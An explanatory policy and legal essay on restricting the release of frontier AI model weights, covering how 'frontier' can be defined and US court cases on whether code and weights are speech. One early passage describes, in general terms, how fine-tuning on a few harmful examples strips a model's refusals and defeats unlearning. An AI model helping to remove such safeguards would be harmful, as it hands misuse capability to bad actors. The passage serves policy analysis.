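# Restricting the release of frontier AI model weights: what counts as frontier, and whether weights are information

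## What model weights are and what "frontier" can mean

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and then uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The weights start out more or less random. The model processes an enormous number of examples in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's answers. The resulting list of numbers, together with the model's architecture (the plan of which numbers multiply which), is enough to run the model. The list contains no sentences or instructions that a person could read. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which can be carried on a consumer external drive.

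The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Governments, and lately some developers, have proposed ruling out open-weight releases of the most capable models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes one such policy, from a Chinese company that owes much of its popularity to free downloads. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that DeepSeek's rival Alibaba had already released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

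Models with publicly released weights are usually called "open source", but most are less open than the term implies, because developers seldom publish the training code and data needed to rebuild them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, divides release options into seven steps, ranging from models that no outsider can access, through those available via chatbots and programming interfaces, to those whose weights, code and data are all free to use. The dispute about restriction mostly concerns the step at which developers release the weights.

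### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A customer of a closed model sends requests to the company that runs it, which can read or refuse them, close the account or change the model at any time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the model without going through that company. In 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, identified three consequences of this. Downloaders can alter the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own examples) at far less than the original cost. They can use it without being observed. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send its records to anyone else.

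Companies already build on models they can download. According to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility".

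Fine-tuning removes safeguards as easily as it adds skills. A model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because its developer trained it to refuse, and further training can undo this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can have the model write them. Techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge are little more durable, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best. Keeping the dangerous material out of the training data seems to provide lasting protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this filtering as ten times as effective as defences added later, though a user can still supply the missing material while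 the model is running.

Safeguards on closed models fail too. Users get around refusals through prompting, and NTIA notes that customers can bypass some safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. But with a closed model, the company has a chance to notice and fix the problem. The largest models also need more hardware than a lone amateur owns, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The hardware barrier offers less protection than it seems to, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and less skilled users then need only download the result.

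Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a protocol in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can delete its own copy of a file, which stops many casual users but not anyone who saved the weights or posted them elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms are also weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes which their licence forbade. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control at publication, but argues that export controls can still work if applied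 at well-chosen chokepoints, and only there.

### The case for restriction and the case for openness

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a mistaken release is permanent and reaches every country at once, whereas a mistaken delay postpones use by some months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) for this reason treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international concern. Such misuse has already occurred. Ding and Anderson report a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Nothing catastrophic had happened when Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, but they thought waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because people may discover that a model is dangerous only after its weights are out.

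Openness has more beneficiaries, and they are easier to name. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study a model's inner workings, which a programming interface does not let them do. Speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that its maker never meant for them, and security teams can run one inside their own networks during an attack. Price also matters a great deal. American closed models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the fragment of text by which companies bill) as Chinese open ones, according to Uren. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, listed lower costs among the benefits of preserving access. Canada's national AI strategy presents open models as an alternative to dependence on a small number of proprietary systems, according to Legal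 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

Many of these benefits do not require the most capable models. Legal 500 describes organisations that use open models for simple tasks and closed ones for hard work, and a ban on publishing a handful of top models would mostly preserve those savings. The ban would do the most harm to outside scrutiny and competition, which matter most for the top models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues repeat this judgement without the condition, in a framework about frontier models.

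### Marginal risk

Both sides argue in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible with available models and other tools. If a search engine yields the same recipe, publishing the model adds little risk. NTIA made the idea stricter by requiring that the risk from open weights exceed all three of the following: the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technologies and lesser models, and the risk from weights already in circulation. This test is hard to apply. For example, CrowdStrike found that the hackers used an open model, but that doesn't establish whether they would have failed without it.

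How much a release changes depends on the baseline. If a developer publishes weights that equal last year's best closed model, the release adds no new ability compared with that model, but it adds a lot compared with the best weights already available for download, because people can now use that ability unmonitored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small steps add up. As a hypothetical example, if a rule allowed any release up to 5 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases in a row could raise the danger by 63 per cent without breaking the rule.

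### Five ways to define a frontier model

In ordinary speech "frontier" means the most advanced models of the moment. A law needs something that an official can check. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out five elements from which lawmakers can build a definition:

- Inputs: the law counts what went into the model, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training took. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used a line of 10^26.
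- Capabilities: the law asks what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act looks for "high impact capabilities".
- Risk: the law names the harm that the model could bring about. The 2023 order listed help for non-experts in making chemical weapons.
- Novelty: the law asks whether the regulator already knows this kind of thing. The paper's example comes from chemistry, where American officials keep a list of known substances and treat anything missing from it as new.
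- Deployment: the law looks at who uses the model and how many they are. The European Union takes the number of registered users into account.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a strong model. Capabilities are more directly related to risk but much harder to measure, and nobody can test them until the model exists. That is a serious defect in a rule about training, but it is manageable in a rule about publishing weights, because the developer can test the finished model before deciding whether to publish. Deployment becomes hard to measure after release, because nobody can count the users once people run a model on their own machines.

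### Fixed lines and moving lines

Whichever element a law uses, it can set an absolute or a relative threshold. An absolute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP or a named dangerous ability, stays the same when other models improve. A relative threshold compares models with one another, as in "among the ten best". In the invented table below, the models Ash, Birch and Cedar exist today, and Dogwood and Elm come out within the year.

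| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Absolute rule (over 10^26), now | Absolute rule, a year later | Relative rule (two largest), now | Relative rule, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 × 10^25 | no | no | no | no |
| Birch | 1.5 × 10^26 | frontier | frontier | frontier | no |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | frontier | frontier | frontier | no |
| Dogwood | 8 × 10^26 | does not exist | frontier | does not exist | frontier |
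| Elm | 2 × 10^27 | does not exist | frontier | does not exist | frontier |

Today both rules cover the same two models, Birch and Cedar. A year later the absolute rule covers four models. The relative rule still covers two, but no longer Birch and Cedar, even though their weights haven't changed. If the law forbids publishing frontier weights and uses the relative rule, Cedar's developer may now publish. If Cedar could help someone build a weapon before, it still can. The absolute rule errs in the other direction, because it would forbid publishing Birch's weights even if a dozen equivalent models were free to download.

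Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same drift for real models. By the estimates they cite, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A relative threshold, set at one tenth of the largest training run so far, would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend. They extrapolated from 2017 to 2023, and their database omits obscure models, so their central estimates are probably too low. American export officials had faced the same problem with supercomputers, which they defined by operations per second. Commercial machines kept passing the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly.

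A threshold that covers a steady number of models suits a regulator with a fixed staff, but the steady number doesn't show that the threshold is set where the danger begins. Developers' own schemes still tend to define thresholds relative to other models. DeepSeek's policy, as Inc. Russia describes it, grades each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Level 1 is below the best open models, level 2 matches or beats them, and level 3 matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one of the four areas. The company must show an adequate safety margin before it publishes a level 3 model. A model can therefore drop from level 3 to level 2 because an American competitor has released a better one. Tse and colleagues also scale their precautions to a model's distance from the leading closed models, but they add fixed "red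 lines" that suspend a release regardless of what competitors have released.

### Three questions for any restriction

A ban on publishing frontier weights needs a threshold, which means deciding what to measure and whether the threshold should change over time. Its supporters also have to answer the objection that weights are information. Free societies seldom forbid people to share knowledge, and weights, as a list of numbers, resemble other information that people publish. But a computer can load weights and use them to do work that no book can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way.

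The effect of a relative rule that bars only the top models depends on whether it still counts the models it has barred. Suppose the authorities in the invented example bar Dogwood and Elm. If the rule ranks only the models people can still obtain, Birch and Cedar return to the top two and the authorities must bar them too, and then Ash. If the rule keeps counting the barred models, Cedar stays free and becomes the strongest model that anyone, including malicious users, can download.

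## Encryption code, bomb designs and gun files: earlier limits on publishing technical information

Much of the legal support for the objection that weights are information comes from the American doctrine against prior restraint. Prior restraint means stopping publication in advance, through a licensing requirement or an injunction, instead of punishing harm afterwards. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts treat prior restraint as the gravest limit on both. People who need an official's permission to publish tend to censor themselves, and an official who can refuse permission can easily hide abuses of that power.

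A government can still overcome the presumption against prior restraint by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In the standard example, from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that a government could stop the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. A government can also overcome the presumption by including safeguards in a licensing scheme. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires a short, fixed deadline for the decision, quick review by a court, and that the censor go to court and prove the case.

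The Supreme Court worked out these rules for newspapers and films. Technical material fits them less well, because a reader can also use it to build or operate something.

### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government then classed encryption software as a munition, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. Exporting encryption software required a licence, but exporting a one-way hash function did not. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-size output, and "one-way" means that nobody can work back from the output to the input. Bernstein thought it absurd to treat the two differently, since anyone could make an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to prove it.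 The program filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an academic paper on his encryption method, the source code for a program that used it, and English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The department answered that he needed one for all three. After a long correspondence failed to resolve the matter, he sued in February 1995. A few months later, the department conceded that its rules did not cover the paper.

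Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court ruled in 1996 that the source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton then moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own licensing rules, and Patel struck those down in 1997. Source code is the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, which a compiler translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Patel considered object code a protected language as well because, in her view, it still contained the text of the source program (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

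The government appealed, and in May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a machine without informing anyone. Fletcher replied that source code cannot run until someone compiles it, and that expression keeps its protection even when it has a practical use. Otherwise, she wrote, people would lose their protection against censorship as soon as computers could obey spoken commands.

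The panel then rejected the licensing scheme because of its details. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no more specific standard limited them. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal a refusal within the department, but no court could review the result. The panel left open whether a tighter scheme would have survived. Fletcher stressed that much software is surely not expressive, and she offered no opinion on object code because Snuffle did not involve any. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would endanger the country directly and immediately.

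Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used the code to discuss ideas, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He therefore saw exporting it as similar to exporting a device. He thought Bernstein could challenge how the rules affected his own scholarship, but could not have them struck down for everyone. The judges mostly agreed about what source code is, but disagreed about whose use of it should count. Fletcher relied on testimony from cryptographers, which the government had not rebutted.

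The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. In September 1999 a majority of the court's active judges voted to have a larger panel rehear the case, and their order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (9th Cir. 1999), withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its regulations, and the case went back to Patel. At a hearing in October 2002 Tony Coppolino, a Justice Department lawyer, told her that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules. For instance, it did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) quotes her as leaving him free to return "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement". The case ended in a dismissal that rested on the government's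 assurances, rather than in the settlement Rozenshtein describes.

*Bernstein*, the case people most often cite for the slogan "code is speech," binds no court because the opinion was withdrawn. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, still credits the encryption cases of the 1990s with helping to establish the principle. Rozenshtein reads the case more modestly, as authority that something can be both code and speech, though he grants that other judges have cited the opinion widely.

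### Courts that called code speech and allowed limits on it

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. It also said he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled code. Junger challenged the rules in court, but the trial judge upheld them, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly for its function and seldom to communicate an idea.

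In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. Under the test he applied, called intermediate scrutiny, the government must have an important interest and show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will in fact reduce it. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh the freedom to publish code, but he found the record insufficient to decide whether it did here. Because the government had just relaxed its rules, he sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new ones, without ruling on whether Junger could post his programs.

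Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, thought the principle would count too many things as speech. In an example Rozenshtein quotes, the best way to explain how a new padlock works is to hand someone the lock, yet nobody thinks this makes the lock speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so code will always pass a test that requires only that it convey information about code. The objection is strongest against Martin's broad wording. It is weaker against the reasoning of the Ninth Circuit panel, which relied on evidence that people in one field used this kind of text to exchange ideas about cryptography.

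Universal City Studios v. Corley was a harder test of the principle because it involved a finished, working program. Film studios encrypted DVDs with CSS so that only licensed players could show them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that turned an encrypted disc into a file anyone could copy. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch films on Linux, an operating system that no licensed player supported. That November Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted an article about DeCSS on its website and attached the program's source code and object code. He testified that journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

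Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids trafficking in technology designed mainly to break digital locks. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that carried it. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The court agreed that computer code can merit First Amendment protection, but it classed the ban as content-neutral because it targeted what the program does to a disc and only incidentally restricted what Corley could tell his readers.

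By the end of 1999, hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS, and many had ignored the studios' demands to remove it. Corley still lost, so prior availability did not protect someone who posted another copy. This is hard to reconcile with Martin's requirement that a restriction actually reduce the harm, unless making a program somewhat harder to find reduces the harm enough.

Bernstein and Corley are fairly easy to reconcile because they concerned different kinds of restriction. Bernstein faced a licensing requirement that let officials refuse for almost any reason, while Corley faced a fixed prohibition that Congress had written and a judge applied after a trial. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein quoted a Supreme Court decision under which a government may sometimes ban a manner of speaking outright even when it could not leave permission to an official's unlimited discretion. A drafter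 who wants to restrict code therefore gains more from precise criteria, deadlines and access to a court than from arguing that code isn't speech.

In two less famous cases, judges also treated code as speech and still ruled for the government. In the first, described in *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022), the State Department controlled the export of a diskette of source code that accompanied the book *Applied Cryptography*. The trial judge assumed that the code was speech and upheld the control. The second, *United States v. Elcom*, concerned a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe e-books. The judge described object code as one more translation of speech into a different language, but refused to dismiss the criminal charges. Rozenshtein says that courts have wisely avoided repeating Patel's view of object code, but the Elcom ruling suggests that at least one judge came close to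 it.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

The encryption disputes concerned tools that many people wanted for ordinary privacy, whereas an earlier case concerned the design of the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was futile and kept citizens out of the debate. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication.

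The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to disclose "restricted data" with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of special nuclear material or its use for energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition depends on subject matter, so a private citizen who has never seen a secret document can produce restricted data through their own reasoning. The government also argued that facts from public sources could become dangerous, and subject to censorship, when an author combined them.

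In March 1979, Judge Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He denied that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of inventive scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, at a time when only five countries had a hydrogen bomb. A concept that seems elementary afterwards can take a long time to find. His example was that French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked the idea that neutrons from one fission could set off further fissions, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

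The defendants said that any diligent reader could find the same facts in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the design described in the manuscript did not appear in the open literature. Warren agreed that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in the public realm. He wrote that even where the facts were public, assembling them took skill, because the author had to separate relevant information from irrelevant and guess correctly. On this reasoning, "already public" is a matter of degree, since scattered facts may be far less useful than a correct synthesis.

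The magazine also cited the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage a cherished right that later judges could restore, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war that nobody could undo. He also doubted that the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

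Supporters of restricting weights make much the same argument about irreversible mistakes. The argument is serious, but it can justify censorship at almost any probability of harm if the outcome is terrible enough. Warren limited it by relying on a statute that named the subject and on a finding that the article contained concepts not otherwise available. He also conceded that wise and patriotic experts had reached opposite conclusions about the danger.

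The injunction ended within the year. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, other newspapers published the information, the government abandoned the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning. If one outsider can work out a secret from open sources, others probably can too, and an injunction against one magazine does not bind them.

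### Printable gun files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas group Defense Distributed, fired a 3D-printed plastic pistol he called the Liberator. Its only unprinted parts were a nail that served as the firing pin and a metal block that satisfied the law on undetectable firearms. The group immediately put the design files online. Huang recounts that within days the State Department warned that the files might count as technical data under the arms-export rules, in which case the group would need permission to publish them. Defense Distributed took them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

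Two years later the group sued, arguing that the files were speech and that the takedown was a prior restraint. The government answered that it was regulating what a printer does with a file, and that untraceable guns could reach criminals and insurgents abroad. The trial judge declined to suspend the rules during the case, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, upheld his decision. It held that the public interest in national security could outweigh even the usual interest in protecting constitutional rights, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. In July 2018 the State Department abruptly reversed its position and agreed to let the group publish. Twenty-one state attorneys general sued to block the agreement, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the release.

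The Commerce Department took over the subject and answered the practical question with a regulation. Under the version in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains under export control if someone posts it online in a format ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. This rule does not cover drawings in a printed book. The department avoided the dispute over whether a gun file is speech by confining the control to files that a machine can execute as they stand.

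### Rules that exempt published knowledge

The gun-file clause is an exception to the much broader published exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations contain most American controls on civilian technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Under the exclusion, in section 734.7, they do not cover unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Making it available through a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors or reviewers also qualifies, if the sender intends it to become public once accepted.

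Publishing a controlled design ends the control. A company may need a licence to email the design to one foreign customer, but if it posts the same design for the whole world, the design ordinarily falls outside the regulations. This rule makes sense as a way to keep officials from censoring science, but much less sense as a way to keep a design from a particular adversary.

A government can withhold the exemption, as the United States did with encryption. The Commerce rules that Patel struck down in 1997 denied encryption software the exclusion that other software had, and they treated posting it on a website that foreigners could reach as an export. Source code could leave the country freely in a printed book but needed a licence on a floppy disk. The present rules still single out encryption, but they demand far less. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, publicly available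 encryption source code is exempt from control if the publisher meets certain notification requirements. The Bureau's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) also removed controls on publicly available object code for mass-market encryption products and on object code whose source already qualified. The legal news service Mondaq (2011) reported the agency's reasoning that anyone can download public software, so dropping the control had no effect on export policy. The same reasoning would apply to any file once it was public, but it has no bearing on whether the government should have allowed the publication.

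A separate exemption covers fundamental research. In *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information*, the Justice Department lawyers Cinquegrana and Shepherd (1984) explain the idea behind it by distinguishing "research information", which people pursue to understand something, from "development information", which helps them make or use a product. The main export laws covered only development information, because nobody could control every finding that might prove useful. Section 734.8 of the current regulations applies a similar principle, exempting technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers generally lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publishing the results.

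Cinquegrana and Shepherd criticized these rules for classifying information by where it falls between pure research and production, when officials control it because of what it enables. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem by covering both research and development. The Invention Secrecy Act instead lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

Congress later limited the President's emergency powers over information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the President, after declaring a national emergency, to block many kinds of dealings with foreign countries and their citizens. In 1984, Cinquegrana and Shepherd thought the act might cover technical information of either kind in a commercial setting. In 1988, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman, which bars the President from using the act to regulate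 or prohibit trade in information and informational materials, directly or indirectly. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and artworks, and in 1994 Congress extended the protection to any format or medium of transmission.

The amendment excludes exports that the government controls under certain other provisions, including those meant to protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons. It also gives no general definition of "informational materials". A novel on a disc clearly qualifies, but a file used mainly to operate a machine raises the same question as the code cases. Here, though, a court would have to answer it by interpreting a statute, which Congress can amend, and could do so without ruling on the Constitution.

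### How the cases compare

For the first four cases, the table gives the ruling from the year listed and leaves out any later history. No court ruled on the speech question in Defense Distributed, so the table shows where that dispute stood in 2018. "Worked by itself" means that the material functioned on ordinary equipment without further design work.

| Case | What the court protected | What it allowed the government or a private party to restrict | Readable by people? | Worked by itself? | Already public? |
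|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein (panel opinion of 1999, later withdrawn) | Encryption source code, against licensing at officials' discretion | Nothing; it left object code undecided | Yes, by programmers | No; it lacked a hash function and needed compiling | No, though suitable hash functions were |
| Junger (2000) | Source code in general | Undecided; national security might justify export controls | Yes, by programmers | No; it needed compiling | No, but he could export the printed chapter |
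| Corley (2001) | Code in principle | Posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to it | Source code yes, object code hardly | Yes, on a PC with a DVD drive | Yes, on hundreds of websites |
| The Progressive (1979) | The article's political argument and non-technical parts | The technical parts, until the government gave up | Yes | No; it needed an industrial state | Disputed; the judge found some concepts that were not |
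| Defense Distributed (2013–2018) | Nothing; no ruling on whether the files were speech | Online publication, while the suit continued | Partly, as a design viewed in software | Nearly; it needed a 3D printer, a nail and some finishing | Yes, after more than 100,000 downloads |

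## Whether model weights are speech, information or a tool

People wrote the encryption programs, the bomb article and the gun designs in the earlier cases, but a training program, not an engineer, sets the billions of numbers in a model's weights. A court could classify the weights as speech, as a tool that people use for speech, or as an ordinary product. Its choice would determine how much the government has to prove before it can stop a release.

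When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little speech beyond what that interest requires. Intermediate scrutiny, the standard in *Junger* and *Corley*, requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. The maker of an ordinary product can seldom rely on the First Amendment.

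### The argument that weights are information

In a March comment to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil-liberties group, conceded the main difficulty, which is that weights are not code. It described them as closer to a very complex database that only a machine can read, recording how strongly fragments of words are associated in the model's training text. The group granted that this difference might matter in court, because the judges in the encryption cases had cared that at least some programmers could read the code.

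It then argued that weights are nonetheless more expressive than encryption software. They reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human language or imagery, and a user who "reads" them with inference software (the program that runs a model) gets explanations, stories and pictures. On this view, weights are "uniquely" expressive and so have a particularly good claim to protection.

The argument depends heavily on the word "reads". Searching a database returns entries that somebody put there, whereas running a model produces sentences that mostly appear nowhere in the training data and that vary with how the question is asked. The comparison with a database works fairly well when a model recalls a memorised fact, but badly when it solves a problem that nobody has posed before.

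Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes a fuller version of the argument, starting from the difference between data and instructions. He complains that lawyers miss this distinction, which is basic to computing, because they call everything in an AI system "code". The algorithms that do the arithmetic and choose the next word are instructions. Courts have generally applied intermediate scrutiny to limits on distributing instructions, for instance on how to evade taxes or make illegal drugs. The weights are data, which normally stay fixed while the algorithms work on them, and he argues that in a language model those data encode a body of speech. He does not extend this claim to models trained on protein structures or Go moves, which he assumes would get whatever protection scientific data get.

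Paradis also bases an argument on the selection of training text. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that a social-media company engages in expressive activity when it curates other people's posts, even if it uses algorithms to do so on a huge scale. Copyright law protects compilations for a similar reason. A model trained on transcripts of Fox News would give a different picture of the world from one trained on transcripts of MSNBC, and Chinese regulators review training data because they want models to express the right ideas. Paradis reasons that if the texts are speech and selecting them is expressive, the model deserves at least as much protection as its parts. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) extends the editorial argument to a developer's choices about how a model should behave and what it should refuse.

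The editorial argument would be strong against a law that told developers which opinions to train into a model. It is much weaker against a rule on publishing the weights of a model that can break into computer networks, because the objection to that model is unrelated to anyone's selection of texts. The distinction between data and instructions is also awkward for regulation, because nearly the same inference software can run a harmless model and a dangerous one. The danger comes from the weights, so a government that could easily restrict only the algorithms would have little control over it.

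EFF's June 2026 statement is headed "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", but most of its reasoning concerns tools. EFF wrote that free expression requires access to software such as language models. It called export controls especially suspect when the government imposes them unilaterally and without clear and fair standards, though it accepted that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation. EFF was objecting to an order against two closed models from the American company Anthropic, so it was defending access to a running model. That defense doesn't depend on the weights themselves being a message.

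### The argument that weights are a tool

Rozenshtein was answering a joint letter organised by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla. To show the difference between code and weights, he printed the source code of a toy model and then its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't get any meaning out of the weights, and a real model has billions of them. Programmers share source code partly to explain things to one another, whereas developers distribute weights so that computers will run them. Rozenshtein admits that there is no sharp boundary between speech and non-speech, but he thinks weights are clearly not speech.

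Kerr's padlock analogy fits weights better than it fitted the source code in *Junger*, because a person who examines a model's weights learns how that model works. Kerr added that the most instructive way to teach somebody how to rob a bank is to rob one. Anyone who defends weights as speech therefore has to find a message in them beyond information about the model, which is why the Center for Democracy & Technology and Paradis both point to the training text.

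Critics of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, called it censorship, partly because it would have made some weights harder to publish. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein replied in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024). The Supreme Court treats conduct as communication when someone means to convey a particular message and an audience would probably understand it. The three argue that publishing weights normally meets neither condition, because no human writes the weights and no human can read them.

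The three lawyers apply similar reasoning to what a model produces. They argue that a developer who builds a machine that can produce almost any sentence does not thereby express those sentences. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and it can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. By contrast, a video game that tells its designer's story does express the designer's ideas, because the designer decided what the player would see.

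Paradis doubts that it matters whether people can read weights. People can't read the marks on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable without a decoder, yet both carry protected speech. Courts also protect music as fully as lyrics, though music has no literal meaning. He acknowledges that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a compressed recording does and isn't meant to reproduce them, but he sees no reason in existing doctrine why either difference should matter. One possible reason is that courts protect a disc because of the performance a musician recorded on it, whereas nobody composed what a model produces.

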